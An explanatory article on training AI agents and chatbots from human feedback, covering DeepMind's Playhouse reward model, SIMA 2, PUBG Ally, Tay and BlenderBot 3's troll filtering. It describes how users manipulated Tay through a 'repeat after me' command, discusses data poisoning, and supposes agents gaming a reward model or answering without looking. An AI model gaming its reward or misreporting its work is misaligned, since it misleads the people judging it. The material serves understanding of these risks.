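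Asking the same question twice can help identify careless voters, who will often contradict themselves. It will not separate trolls from people with unusual tastes, since both may answer consistently. Removing inconsistent voters can also change the result considerably. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removed inconsistent raters from data used to train language models, the majority's view of whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. The inconsistent answers leaned in particular directions, so a larger crowd would not have cancelled them out.

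Researchers are now using reliability estimates to train language models too. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) describes a method that infers each annotator's reliability from the annotators' disagreements and adjusts how much each judgement affects the model. The method requires a record of who gave each judgement, and for one dataset the researchers had to use a rough substitute.

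Users sometimes explain their votes without being asked. In the 2017 robot experiment, two users disagreed about whether a blue robot was obeying the command "run". One voted no and explained that the robot was only walking. The other had voted yes and replied, "thats how i run". The program counted one vote for and one against, and did not use the explanations.

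## DeepMind's Playhouse: turning human judgements into a reward model

Viewers of Twitch Plays Robotics voted on only about 1% of the robots' trials. Any agent that learns directly from people faces this shortage of feedback, because it can act for far longer than anyone will watch. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI lab, addressed this by collecting human judgements in advance and training a reward model to predict them. The agent then learned from the model's predictions without anyone watching.

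The researchers worked in the Playhouse, a 3D virtual house whose rooms, furniture and toys change between sessions. Only two or three people or agents take part at a time, far fewer than in LambdaMOO. They walk about as simple robots, pick things up and send each other messages.

### Why nobody rewarded the agent live

An untrained agent moves at random and will almost never put a toy duck on a shelf, so a person watching it would have almost nothing to reward. The Interactive Agents Team (2021) concluded in *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* that people could not train such an agent by reward alone unless they interacted with it on an enormous scale and at great speed. People are also more willing to keep interacting with an agent that already behaves somewhat sensibly.

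In the published training settings, the agent received a new picture of its surroundings 3.75 times a second, and each policy update used 96 stretches of play, each 50 steps long. If a step is one new picture, each update used about 21 minutes of play, and 100,000 updates would use about four years of it.

Even attentive judges react only occasionally. DeepMind's raters made an average of 14 marks per five-minute episode. The agent received 1,125 pictures in that time, so there was about one mark for every 80 pictures. A reward model can fill the gaps by scoring every step.

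Programmers could not simply write the reward themselves, because a request to put a cup "near" somebody can be phrased in many ways and satisfied in many places, and people disagree about what counts as near.

### From imitation to marked videos

The agent first learned by imitating people. In each recorded episode, one person, the setter, gave tasks to another, the solver. In some episodes, the setter received a prompt such as "Ask the other player to hand you something" and turned it into a specific request, sometimes with an extra condition, such as using words like "behind" or avoiding the word "door". In others, setters could ask for more or less what they liked. The researchers trained the agent to imitate the solver in 275,676 of these five-minute episodes. It also learned to tell whether a picture and a message came from the same episode, which helped it connect words with objects.

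People then acted as setters, with the agent as solver. The agent made mistakes that human solvers rarely made, so these sessions gave raters more errors to mark. In some sessions, a second person watched from the agent's viewpoint, took over when it was failing, finished the task and handed back control.

Raters later watched recordings of all these kinds of session, with instructions to mark the moments when the solver made progress or went wrong (Interactive Agents Team, 2022, *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). If the instruction was to put an orange duck on the bedroom shelf, picking up the duck and entering the bedroom each deserved a positive mark, while picking up something else or knocking objects over deserved a negative one. Raters also marked each of the solver's remarks, and a relevant question such as "The white or the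 red one?" counted as progress.

They made 5,104,000 marks on 364,690 episodes, about three and a half years of footage. By comparison, Cobot received feedback on 3,171 actions in five months.

### The comparison formula

Developers often train reward models by showing people two attempts and asking which is better. This works well when a language model has written two summaries of the same article. Two sessions in the Playhouse may have different rooms, tasks and conversations, so comparing them makes little sense. The researchers instead compared moments within a single session, and treated the later of two moments as better if a rater had made a positive mark between them.

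The reward model gives each moment a utility, U, a number that should be higher the better the session has gone so far. The formula, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns the difference between two utilities into a probability:

P(later is better) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(U_later − U_earlier))

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model gives a utility of 0.2 to the moment before the agent picks up the duck and 1.0 to the moment after. From the difference of 0.8, the model calculates the probability that the later moment is better as 1 ÷ (1 + e^−0.8), or 69%. If the rater made a positive mark between the two moments, the penalty is −ln 0.69, or 0.37. Training adjusts the model to reduce this penalty, which widens the gap between the utilities. With a gap of 2, the probability would be 88% and the penalty 0.13. If the rater had instead made a negative mark, the penalty for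 the original utilities would have been −ln 0.31, or 1.17, and training would have narrowed the gap.

The researchers applied this to pairs of moments with one or more marks between them, all of the same kind. When there were no marks between two moments, training pulled their utilities together. The researchers ignored pairs with both kinds of mark between them.

The agent's reward at each step is the change in utility since the last step. A fully trained model might score the duck task like this:

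| Moment | Utility | Reward since the previous moment |
|---|---|---|
| The setter gives the instruction | 0.0 | n/a |
| The agent picks up the duck | 2.0 | +2.0 |
| It drops the duck in the corridor | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| It picks the duck up again | 2.0 | +1.5 |
| It puts the duck on the shelf | 4.0 | +2.0 |

The rewards add up to 4.0, the difference between the last utility and the first. Dropping the duck and picking it up again adds nothing to the total, so the agent can't gain reward by repeating this. This holds only if the model gives the same utility each time the duck is in the agent's hand. It might not, because it scores the whole session so far, not just the current picture.

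A simpler design would give the agent +1 or −1 whenever the model predicts that a rater would make a mark. If raters notice pick-ups more reliably than drops, an agent could collect reward by repeatedly picking up and dropping the duck. The researchers tried a reward model of this kind, and it produced a better agent than imitation alone but a clearly worse one than the comparison formula did. They did not establish whether this kind of behaviour was the reason.

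### Training against recorded setters

For reinforcement learning, the researchers rebuilt the rooms from a recorded session and replayed the setter's words and movements while the agent acted freely. The reward model scored the result. They continued imitation training alongside this and added a small penalty for drifting from the starting policy, which mattered only for the part of the policy that decided when to speak.

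A replayed setter cannot respond to the agent. If the agent asks whether the setter meant the red ball or the white one, the recording just continues, so this method is poorly suited to teaching conversation. The researchers also tried letting a second agent play the setter. Solvers trained this way did as well with live people as those trained with replayed setters, but worse in difficult test scenarios.

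### What 92% of human performance means

In the final test, people gave the agent about 3.5 instructions per five-minute session and marked whether it had carried out each one. It succeeded 89% of the time. Interactive Agents Team reported this as 92% of the human success rate in one part of the paper and 93% in another.

If the agent's 89% success rate is 92% or 93% of the human rate, human solvers must have succeeded about 96% of the time. The agent therefore failed roughly three times as often as people did, in 11% of cases compared with about 4%. Its job was also easier than the phrase "human performance" suggests, since it was fetching toys and answering questions about rooms for people who were mostly content to let it succeed.

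The imitation agent of 2021 had succeeded 75% of the time with people who were not looking for its weaknesses. That was a separate evaluation, so the 14-point difference is only a rough guide to what reinforcement learning added. The direct comparisons in 2022 are more reliable:

| Test | Who decided whether the agent succeeded | Agent with reinforcement learning, compared with imitation alone |
|---|---|---|
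| Live sessions | The person giving the instructions | Significantly more successful, and quicker |
| 162 difficult scenarios, 10 attempts at each | People watching recordings | Significantly more successful |
| Putting one object next to another | A program | About twice the success rate |

On the last two tests it also beat an imitation agent more than twice its size. The improvement was larger for moving things around than for answering questions.

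### Gaming the reward model

An agent trained against a reward model can hack its reward by exploiting the model's errors. Suppose raters have praised hundreds of agents for bringing ducks to shelves, and the model has learned to give a high score to images that show a duck over a shelf. An agent might learn to hold the duck close to its viewpoint so that it covers the shelf in the image, which scores just as well. The raters never marked this as a mistake because no agent did it while they were watching.

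The Interactive Agents Team acknowledged that a reward model gives useful judgements only about behaviour close to what raters have seen, and that training moves the agent away from that behaviour. As a precaution, they invented mistakes for about a third of the episodes, pairing the solver's behaviour with the wrong instruction or a question with the wrong answer. These extra examples were meant to teach the reward model that competent-looking behaviour is bad if it has nothing to do with the request.

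The researchers also checked the agent's reward on sessions it had not trained on, and it rose as much as on those it had. This rules out memorising particular sessions but not exploiting the reward model, since the same model scored both sets and the same trick would have worked on both. When they replaced an agent's correct answers with wrong ones, the model gave the wrong answers negative rewards. The penalties were smaller for plausible wrong answers than for incoherent ones, so an agent that doesn't know the answer still loses least by making a believable guess.

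The agent's success rose both as judged by people in the live sessions and as measured by programs that checked simple tasks. This is the best evidence that it improved, because it had not trained on either measure. Any errors the agent found in the reward model did not cancel out what it had learned.

A more lasting remedy is to have raters judge the new agent as well. The researchers tested this on one task, building towers. They collected 55,000 episodes with the imitation agent, had raters mark them, and trained a reward model and a new agent. They then collected another 66,000 episodes with the new agent, which made different mistakes, and repeated the process. The second agent built towers more successfully than people did in the same test. LIGHT ran a similar feedback loop with its players' dialogue, but here people judged the agent as well as talking to it.

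An exact reward would not have solved the problem either. The researchers trained one agent on six simple tasks for which a program could check success perfectly. It did well on those tasks but poorly with people, who asked for many other things.

### What raters could not see

Raters saw each recording only from the solver's point of view, though they could wind it back and forth, which Twitch viewers voting on a delayed video could not. For example, if the setter asks whether there is a purple rocket in the room, the agent might glance at half the room and say no. A rater who has seen only that half can't know that the rocket is behind the sofa. If raters mark such answers correct, the agent can learn to answer without looking. A setter in a live session can walk round the sofa and check, which is another reason to trust the live results more than the reward model's scores.

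Raters also tend to judge one moment at a time. They may see tidying a shelf to make room for the duck as a mistake, because the agent is handling objects nobody mentioned. The Interactive Agents Team warned that an agent trained on such ratings may avoid a step that raters have often marked down, even when it is the only way to reach the goal. The training settings also favoured immediate rewards, cutting a reward's value by 4% for every step of delay. If a step is one new picture, a reward ten seconds away was worth about a fifth of an immediate one.

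### Recruited raters and an open public

Most episodes had a single rater, and the average was 1.2. In Twitch Plays Robotics, trials that received any votes had about as many voters each, yet the robots barely improved. The number of judges per episode therefore can't explain why the Playhouse agents did so much better. DeepMind's raters had written instructions with examples, could take their time, and judged hundreds of thousands of episodes of similar tasks. A reward model trained on all those episodes can average out one rater's mistake, whereas a robot on Twitch depended on whatever vote it received.

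Recruiting people also spared the researchers most of the trouble that public systems have with trolls. LIGHT, for example, was open to anyone who followed an advertisement. DeepMind's researchers asked setters to keep their free requests close to the prompts and watched for ethical problems. They also told some participants to try to defeat the agent, and used those sessions to build the 162 difficult scenarios.

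Raters in the Playhouse also had an easier question to answer than Cobot's users. They judged things like whether a duck was on a shelf, which is mostly a matter of fact, whereas Cobot's users judged things like whether a roll call was welcome, which depends on who is in the room. DeepMind's method counted every mark equally and learned one standard of success, so its results provide little evidence of how a reward model would handle users who want incompatible things.

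### SIMA 2: tasks and scores from a language model

By November 2025, when Google DeepMind announced SIMA 2, a language model could do some of the raters' work. SIMA 2 is an agent for 3D video games such as Valheim and No Man's Sky. It sees the screen, uses the keyboard and mouse, and talks to the player. The agent is a version of Gemini, Google's family of language models. The SIMA Team trained it further on recordings of people playing, some of them in pairs of setter and solver (*SIMA 2*, 2025).

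Reinforcement learning came next, with rewards from programs that checked whether a task was complete. People still supplied most of the tasks. Google's contractors started at random points in a game, explored, and suggested things a player could do from there. The researchers then removed any task a person could not finish in time.

Gemini took over in a further stage, which the SIMA Team call self-improvement. One Gemini model proposes a task that looks achievable, the agent attempts it, and another Gemini model scores a video of the attempt from 0 to 100. The score reflects whether the agent finished the task and whether it did anything unnecessary, and 50 counts as success. The agent then trains on its scored attempts. The task-setting model can also use the scores to set more practice in the agent's weak skills.

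| | Playhouse agent (2022) | SIMA 2, main training | SIMA 2, self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the tasks | Human setters | Mostly contractors | Gemini, or people for one fixed list |
| What supplied the reward | A model trained on 5.1 million human marks | Programs that check for success | Gemini, following a rubric |
| What people contributed to the reward | Every mark | The checking programs | Comparisons of a small set of videos, used to adjust the rubric |

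The researchers tried the last stage in ASKA, a Viking survival game that SIMA 2 had not trained on. At first the agent succeeded at less than a quarter of the tasks on a fixed list, such as gathering berries or putting out a campfire. After several rounds it scored above 50 on all of them, and its average score was higher than that of people who had played for at least several hours.

Gemini gave all those scores, including the human players' scores. They would have risen in the same way if the agent had found a way to get high marks without doing the tasks. The comparison with people is even weaker, because only the agent had trained to score well with Gemini. Scores also rose in photorealistic scenes generated by another Google model and in types of scene the agent had not practised in, but Gemini judged those too.

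A second experiment in ASKA offers better evidence because it measured progress by the game's own rules rather than by Gemini's assessment. The researchers gave the agent instructions by hand and recorded how far it advanced through the game's sequence of tools and buildings. An agent that had practised on Gemini's tasks got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour.

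Gemini has not replaced human raters in the final test. For tasks that no program could check, the SIMA Team had five people rate each video, because raters did not always agree. AI judges have replaced people most in practice sessions, where the agent makes far more attempts than people could watch and a wrong score does limited harm. But a judge's consistent mistakes will still affect what the agent learns, as they did in Kongsilp's simulated shop.

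### Krafton's internet cafés

Krafton, the company behind PUBG: Battlegrounds, still used human players in 2026 to train PUBG Ally, an AI teammate that talks with the player and fights alongside them. According to Inven Global's *'AI PUBG Teammate' Raised Through Tens of Thousands of Matches*, the company rented entire internet cafés, recruited more than 1,000 players and had them play about 40,000 matches with unfinished versions of Ally. It kept installing improved versions as the data came in.

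In an interview on the website of the chipmaker NVIDIA, whose software Ally uses, Krafton's Hyunseung Kim and Yujeong Son explain that they trained a small language model for Ally on example responses from a larger one. The small model runs on the player's computer, and a separate set of rules handles aiming and other quick reactions. Players mainly helped Krafton judge which versions were better, through surveys, comments and tests that gave different versions to different players.

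The most useful lesson from the testers was that they judged quality differently from Krafton. The company had begun with a formula that combined several weighted measures of Ally's speech and actions, but testers ranked the versions in a considerably different order from the formula's. Krafton released several versions with each update and kept adjusting the weights until the formula reflected what players valued. Like DeepMind's reward model, the formula stands in for human judgement, but it has only a few adjustable numbers, which staff can read.

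Krafton's head of game AI research, Seong Jun-sik, told reporters that people dislike bots that play too well and that the aim was a humanlike partner, according to 곽 (2026), in *크래프톤 "AI 봇 너무 잘하면 이용자가 싫어해…사람 같은 캐릭터 목표"*, an article on a Korean news site. A reward for winning matches would not have captured that aim.

Krafton opened Ally to the public for two weeks from 17 June 2026 and told players that it does not learn while they play. It does remember things about each player between matches. One tester asked it to look out for a Beryl, a type of rifle, and from the next match on it found one without being asked. Each player's memories are kept in a separate profile, much as each of Cobot's users had a separate policy, so a prankster who filled their profile with nonsense would presumably spoil only their own teammate.

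*AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey of research, gives one public result from the beta, a questionnaire answered by players in 141 countries, with a net recommendation of +25.1 percentage points. Net recommendation normally means the share who would recommend something minus the share who would not. People who gave up on Ally after one match were probably less likely to answer. Krafton does not appear to have published a comparison between versions trained with and without the café players' feedback, so the size of their contribution is unknown.

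## Tay and BlenderBot 3: public chatbots and users who teach them badly

Krafton told the public that PUBG Ally would not learn from players' matches. Microsoft was less cautious with Tay, a chatbot it released on Twitter and two messaging services on 23 March 2016. Tay imitated a 19-year-old American woman, and Microsoft promised that it would get smarter the more people chatted with it. Within a day, Tay had praised Hitler and Microsoft had taken it offline.

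Six years later, Meta released BlenderBot 3, another chatbot meant to improve by talking to the public. This time the developers expected some users to teach it badly and tried to identify them.

### Tay's sixteen hours

Microsoft built Tay from anonymised public data and material by professional comedians, according to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm*. Tay sent more than 96,000 tweets, according to MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016). That is about 100 a minute, too many for staff to review before they were posted.

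The most detailed timeline comes from a blogger at Exploring Possibility Space (2016), who pieced it together from tweets and 4chan posts. Users of a 4chan board known for baiting people started a thread about Tay at 11:00. For almost six hours they goaded Tay more or less at random, with little success. At about 16:50 a Twitter user discovered that Tay would repeat any text after the words "repeat after me". Five minutes later, somebody posted instructions on the board.

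BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* describes one user who tried to get an antisemitic remark out of Tay. Tay declined to comment, so the user told it to repeat the remark, and it did. Other people sent Tay pictures of Hitler to exploit a game in which it circled a face in a photograph and added a caption.

Tay signed off shortly after midnight. Ethics Unwrapped's *A.I. & Trust* (2025) puts its time online at less than 16 hours. Microsoft deleted many of the tweets and blocked users who had provoked them. A spokesperson blamed "a coordinated effort by some users", according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. On 25 March Peter Lee, a corporate vice president, apologised in Microsoft's *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016). He wrote that his team had built in a lot of filtering and stress-tested Tay, but had made a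 "critical oversight" about this attack. According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back on Twitter on 30 March while testing it, and shut it down again after it tweeted about drugs.

### What Tay learned and what it only repeated

People often cite Tay as a chatbot that learned racism from its users. BuzzFeed News reported in 2016 that people fed Tay hateful language until it produced such language by itself, but gave no technical evidence. PromptRiskDB, an online catalogue of attacks on AI systems, classifies the episode as data poisoning, the corruption of the material a system learns from. Its entry describes Tay repeating abuse, unprompted, to innocent users.

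Journalists who looked at the tweets were less sure. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) found that many of the nastiest ones were Tay repeating text at users' request. Quartz's *Microsoft’s AI millennial chatbot became a racist jerk* called it unclear how much Tay had learned. The blogger at Exploring Possibility Space first wrote that Tay had added the repeated text to its vocabulary and reused it later, but withdrew the claim after looking for examples and finding none. The blogger had no access to Tay's code, and Microsoft was deleting tweets at the time, so the search may have missed a few examples.

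Tay also said some offensive things that nobody had dictated. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, it replied that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". The Verge found that Tay had called feminism a cancer and said it loved feminism within the same 15 hours.

Such replies do not show where Tay's words came from. Tay might have learned them from users that day or from the public data it started with. It might also have joined harmless pieces into an offensive sentence, which is how the blogger explained the remark about Gervais. The contradictory remarks about feminism fit any of these explanations, since views on each side would have appeared in both the original data and users' messages that day.

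Microsoft's logs could settle the question. If a phrase was missing from the original data and appeared in unprompted replies only after users had typed it, Tay probably learned it from them. Microsoft does not appear to have published such an analysis, and the BBC reporter Dave Lee noted in *Tay* that Peter Lee had not explained what the vulnerability was. The evidence therefore supports a coordinated attack that relied heavily on one command, plus some offensive replies of unknown origin. It does not establish that Tay had views or that users changed them in 16 hours.

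If a bot repeats whatever people tell it to, its developers can stop it from repeating slurs by removing the command or filtering its output. Screening the training data would not help, because the bot can repeat a slur without learning it. Goertzel had expected pranksters to teach his virtual parrots properly because a fluent parrot is more fun, but Tay's pranksters amused themselves by having it repeat their words, without teaching it anything.

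Users can poison a chatbot that does learn from them. The blogger quotes a developer whose bot became casually racist a day or two after its release. From the logs, the developer attributed this to one vitriolic person. The developer left the bot running, and months later it was much less racist but still occasionally made racist remarks. A single anecdote is weak evidence, but it shows the kind of record missing for Tay.

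### What BlenderBot 3 asked its users

BlenderBot 3 could search the internet and remember things a user had told it earlier. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes how Meta put the chatbot on a public website in August 2022 for adults in the United States. Users could give any of its messages a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After a thumbs-down, they could choose a reason: off topic, nonsensical or incorrect, rude or inappropriate, spam, or something else. The bot then apologised and sometimes asked what it should have done better.

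Unlike Tay, BlenderBot 3 did not learn during conversations. Meta planned to collect the data, filter it and train a new version on a large batch, so a troll could not teach the bot something and have it repeat it to others the same day. A separate program also checked each user message and each reply before it appeared. If either seemed unsafe, the bot changed the subject. Users could untick a box to keep a conversation out of the research data.

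The researchers had already compared several kinds of feedback, using paid crowdworkers and an older model, BlenderBot 2. To answer a question, that model wrote a search query, picked a useful passage from the results and wrote a reply, so a person could correct the step that had gone wrong as well as judge the reply.

| Feedback used to improve BlenderBot 2 | Share of replies that crowdworkers called good |
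|---|---|
| None | 33.2% |
| Comments in the person's own words | 37.0% |
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down (better of two training methods) | 37.8% |
| A better reply written by the person | 40.3% |
| A correction to the step that failed | 42.0% |
| Step corrections and thumbs together | 47.0% |

Each kind of feedback needed its own training method, so the table compares methods as well as feedback. Still, detailed corrections helped more than thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings alone, and the public website mostly collected those ratings.

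Users' judgements were fairly good in an early test. Crowdworkers agreed with 70% of users' likes and 79% of their dislikes. Shuster and colleagues counted a message as disliked if any of three crowdworkers disliked it, which made agreement with dislikes easier and agreement with likes harder.

The users' own messages were a bigger problem. Crowdworkers judged 31% of the human messages in the sample to be poor, and 42% of those, or about 13% of all the human messages, to be rude or inappropriate. People who sent one unsafe message were more likely than others to send another, so the researchers had reason to judge users as well as messages.

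### Seven kinds of user

It is hard to test a troll filter on real conversations because nobody knows for certain who the trolls are. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, built a test called SafetyMix in which they did know. They took messages that crowdworkers had written and labelled as safe or unsafe, and assigned them to imaginary users, about ten messages each. Helpers kept the correct labels. For the trolls, the researchers changed the labels in various ways:

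| User | Messages | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Helper | Ordinary, safe and unsafe | Correct |
| Troll | Ordinary, safe and unsafe | Reversed 80% of the time |
| Master troll | Deliberately difficult, safe and unsafe | Reversed 80% of the time |
| Lazy troll | Ordinary, safe and unsafe | Chosen at random 80% of the time |
| Safe troll | Ordinary and difficult, safe and unsafe | Always "safe" |
| Unsafe troll | Ordinary and difficult, safe and unsafe | Always "unsafe" |
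| Gaslight troll | Difficult and unsafe only | Always "safe" |

A difficult unsafe message might contain no swear words and be cruel only because of what it implies.

The researchers then trained a small language model on 200 of these messages to tell safe ones from unsafe ones. They tested it on 1,000 other messages with correct labels, weighting mistakes on safe and unsafe messages equally so that guessing would give a 50% error rate. The results are for this small classifier and do not show how much worse a full chatbot's conversation would become.

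### Finding bad labels without an answer key

The filters had to find false labels without access to the true ones. They began with cross-validation, in which a program divides the training messages into groups, trains a classifier on all but one group, and uses it to predict the labels in the remaining group. The program repeats this for every group, so each message gets a prediction from a classifier that was not trained on it.

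Message-level filtering removes every message whose label disagrees with the prediction. User-level filtering removes everything a user sent if too many of that user's labels disagree. Ju and colleagues also combined the two, removing the worst users and then any suspicious messages from the rest. A fourth method blended trust in the message with trust in its sender. Half the users are trolls in every row of the table except the first. The last column shows what filtering could achieve with perfect knowledge of which labels were false.

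| Users mixed with helpers | No filter | Messages | Users | Users and messages | Blended score | Perfect filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 4% | 4% |
| Trolls | 31% | 19% | 23% | 12% | 15% | 8% |
| Master trolls | 29% | 18% | 23% | 11% | 14% | 5% |
| Lazy trolls | 16% | 8% | 13% | 8% | 9% | 6% |
| Safe trolls | 21% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 17% | 6% |
| Unsafe trolls | 22% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 21% | 5% |
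| Gaslight trolls | 21% | 31% | 38% | 28% | 30% | 5% |

Ordinary trolls raised the error rate from 4% to 31%. Removing both suspicious users and suspicious messages lowered it to 12%. Filtering only by user did worse because these trolls told the truth a fifth of the time, so the filter either discarded their good labels or kept their bad ones.

The combined filter worked despite being imprecise, because for this task a small set with a lower share of false labels was better than a large set with a higher share. The filter caught 83% of the false labels, but only 54% of what it removed was false. If trolls supplied 100 of the 200 messages and mislabelled 80 of them, it would remove about 66 false labels and about 57 correct ones. That would leave 77 messages, 14 of them with false labels, and reduce the share of false labels from 40% to about 18%.

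### Blending trust in a message and its sender

The blended method gives each message a score:

score = α × f + (1 − α) × g

Here f is trust in the message, the probability that the cross-validation classifier gives to the label the user chose, and g is the average of f over the same user's other messages. α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the message itself counts. The program removes messages that score below a cut-off.

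Suppose two users each submit "That referee belongs in a bin" and mark it safe. The classifier thinks there is a 60% chance that it is unsafe, so f is 0.4 for both. With α set to 0.5 and a cut-off of 0.5, their records decide the matter (all the numbers are invented):

| | First user | Second user |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in this message (f) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Trust in the user's three other messages | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 |
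| Average of those (g) | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Score | 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6 | 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3 |
| Result | Keep | Remove |

A message-level filter with the same cut-off would have removed both. With the blended score, a borderline message is more likely to be kept if the user who sent it has a good record.

Ju and colleagues tried the same idea on 527 messages from 81 real BlenderBot 3 conversations. Considering the sender's other messages helped them find messages that crowdworkers had judged poor. The users had not labelled their own messages, so this was a test of detecting bad messages, not false feedback. The result supports the idea that someone who behaves badly once is likely to do so again, but it doesn't show that the method can catch someone who writes politely and votes maliciously.

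A user's record also takes time to build. A filter has no other messages to average when someone opens a new account for every message, and it has even less to examine when attackers only vote.

### Why the filter helps gaslight trolls

Gaslight trolls send only difficult unsafe messages and mark them all as safe. With no filter, the error rate was 21%. The combined filter raised it to 28%, and removing users entirely raised it to 38%.

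Each of these filters compares labels with the predictions of a classifier trained on the same contaminated data. Ordinary trolls contradict the helpers about similar messages, and they contradict themselves, so the classifier can still learn roughly what is unsafe. But the helpers in this test send only ordinary messages, so nobody contradicts the gaslight trolls about difficult ones, and the classifier learns that veiled cruelty is safe.

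Suppose a gaslight troll marks "Nobody would notice if you stopped coming" as safe. The classifier was trained on many similar messages with the same label, so it gives this one a 20% chance of being unsafe. Trust in the troll's label is 0.8, and the filter keeps the example. A helper then marks "You should stop coming, everyone hates you" as unsafe. The classifier has learned to rate such remarks as safe, so trust in the helper's label might be only 0.3, and the filter deletes one of the few examples that could have corrected the classifier.

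The figures for message-level filtering fit this explanation. The filtering found only 12% of the gaslight trolls' false labels, and 71% of the labels it removed were correct. But the explanation is incomplete, because removing entire users caught 63% of the false labels without losing any correct ones and still produced the worst classifier of all. Ju and colleagues suggest that the lack of correctly labelled difficult messages is part of the problem, but they do not explain why removing users gave the worst result.

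A perfect filter reduced the error rate to 5%, so the helpers' messages contained enough information to learn the task. The filters needed some outside source of truth to find that information. A few dozen difficult messages labelled by trusted people might serve as that source, although SafetyMix did not include that test.

### Honest users who look like trolls

Like the reliability estimates that Chhan and colleagues used to weight voters, these filters can mistake sincere disagreement for bad faith.

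Suppose a user marks jokes about disabled people as unsafe, when most of the others find them harmless. The classifier has learned the majority's view, so the average trust in this user's labels is 0.2. The user then labels a plain insult as unsafe, and the classifier gives this label a trust of 0.7. The blended score is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.45. With a cut-off of 0.5, the user's low average causes the filter to remove a label that the classifier had scored as correct.

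The jokes matter more than the insult because this user may have been the only one telling the developers about something their classifier had missed. If a filter removes the user's labels, the classifier will look more accurate by its own standard, and the next round of training data will contain even less evidence that anybody objects.

SafetyMix cannot measure this drawback because all its honest users agree with the answer key. With no trolls, the combined filter raised the error rate only from 4% to 5%, but an average over all users would look much the same whether the lost labels came from people at random or mostly from one small group.

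Developers could have people review a user's labels before discarding all of them. Ju and colleagues mention having engaged users judge suspected trolls, much as Wikipedia's editors deal with vandalism. Cobot's developers similarly let chosen regulars decide whom it should ignore. Reviewers can tell a consistent objection from a prank more easily than a program that receives only a safe or unsafe label, though they may be impatient with minority views too.

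### What BlenderBot 3x gained from the public

Meta used the conversations to train an improved version, BlenderBot 3x. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, studied 227,637 conversations from the first three and a half months. They classified about a quarter of these as adversarial, meaning that an automatic safety check had flagged more than 5% of the messages in each.

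People in those conversations often rated the chatbot's replies honestly, even though they wrote badly themselves. Crowdworkers approved of only 45.5% of their messages, compared with 75.4% in other conversations. But the crowdworkers approved of 80.9% of the replies these users had liked, and only 35.6% of the replies the users had marked as off topic. Rudeness is therefore a poor guide to whether a user's feedback is false.

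The researchers trained a reward model to sort replies into good and bad, and used user-level filtering to clean up the public's feedback.

| Training data for the reward model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 94,428 thumbs from users | 80.7% |
| The same, after removing suspicious users | 82.0% |
| 22,928 labels from paid crowdworkers | 88.8% |
| Crowdworkers' labels and filtered thumbs | 89.2% |

Filtering the public's feedback added 1.3 percentage points, while a much smaller set of labels from paid crowdworkers did far better than the public's labels, filtered or unfiltered. The comparison favours the crowdworkers somewhat, because other crowdworkers supplied the correct answers for the test. Even so, trolls do not seem to have been the main problem with the public's feedback. Much of the remaining error probably came from ordinary disagreement and carelessness, which this kind of filter can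 only partly remove.

Xu and colleagues then compared ways of using the data to train a smaller version of the chatbot. Training it to copy the users' messages made it worse, although copying players had worked well in LIGHT. LIGHT's players played the same kind of role as the characters they trained, whereas BlenderBot's users were often testing or insulting it.

Training directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings gave mixed results. The researchers got better results when the reward model labelled all the chatbot's past replies, including the great majority that nobody had rated. They trained the chatbot to imitate the good replies. For the bad ones, they used a method called Cringe loss, which takes each word in a reply, picks another word to which the chatbot gave a high probability at that point, and makes the original word less probable relative to it. They then had the new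 chatbot write more replies, labelled those in the same way and trained it again.

In a test on 213 conversations that the researchers considered safe, crowdworkers judged 94.4% of BlenderBot 3x's replies after three rounds at full size to be good, compared with 85.3% for BlenderBot 3. In 957 public conversations, users liked 3.47% of BlenderBot 3x's messages and disliked 1.40%. They liked 2.12% of BlenderBot 3's messages and disliked 1.63%.

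The public's conversations contributed to the gain, but the final reward model also learned from the paid labels and existing safety data. In the smaller chatbot, a reward model trained only on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings produced most of the improvement in predicted quality, but only about a quarter of the improvement in how closely replies matched ones written by experts. Xu and colleagues also dropped good replies from conversations with users who had sent unsafe messages, but they did not train a full-size version without this precaution, so its contribution is unknown.

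### Approval did not make the chatbot safer

Training with the reward model did not help the smaller chatbot handle abuse. In the most hostile conversations, an automatic check rated 64.2% of the original chatbot's replies as safe, compared with 59.8% after it was trained on replies that the reward model had sorted into good and bad. The researchers thought that the reward model measured many things besides safety and scored some unsafe replies as good.

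The researchers tried training the chatbot to answer unsafe messages with a fixed sentence proposing another topic. This raised the safety figure to 99.4%, but the chatbot began to change the subject in harmless conversations too, and the share of its replies that the reward model rated as good fell from 90.4% to 39.7%. They solved most of this by varying the sentence so that it named the topic and by adding examples of harmless conversations in which changing the subject was the wrong answer. The chatbot then scored 99.6% for safety with no loss in rated quality. The same safety program had chosen the training examples and marked the test, so the true safety figure may be lower.

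The amount of abuse also depended on how people arrived. The few users Meta attracted with a small advertising campaign before the launch were much less hostile. After the press coverage, many more people came to argue about politics or to get the chatbot to talk about Facebook and Meta's chief executive. Microsoft had released bots similar to Tay in China and Japan without comparable trouble, according to BuzzFeed News. A quiet trial can therefore mislead developers about how many trolls their filter will have to handle.

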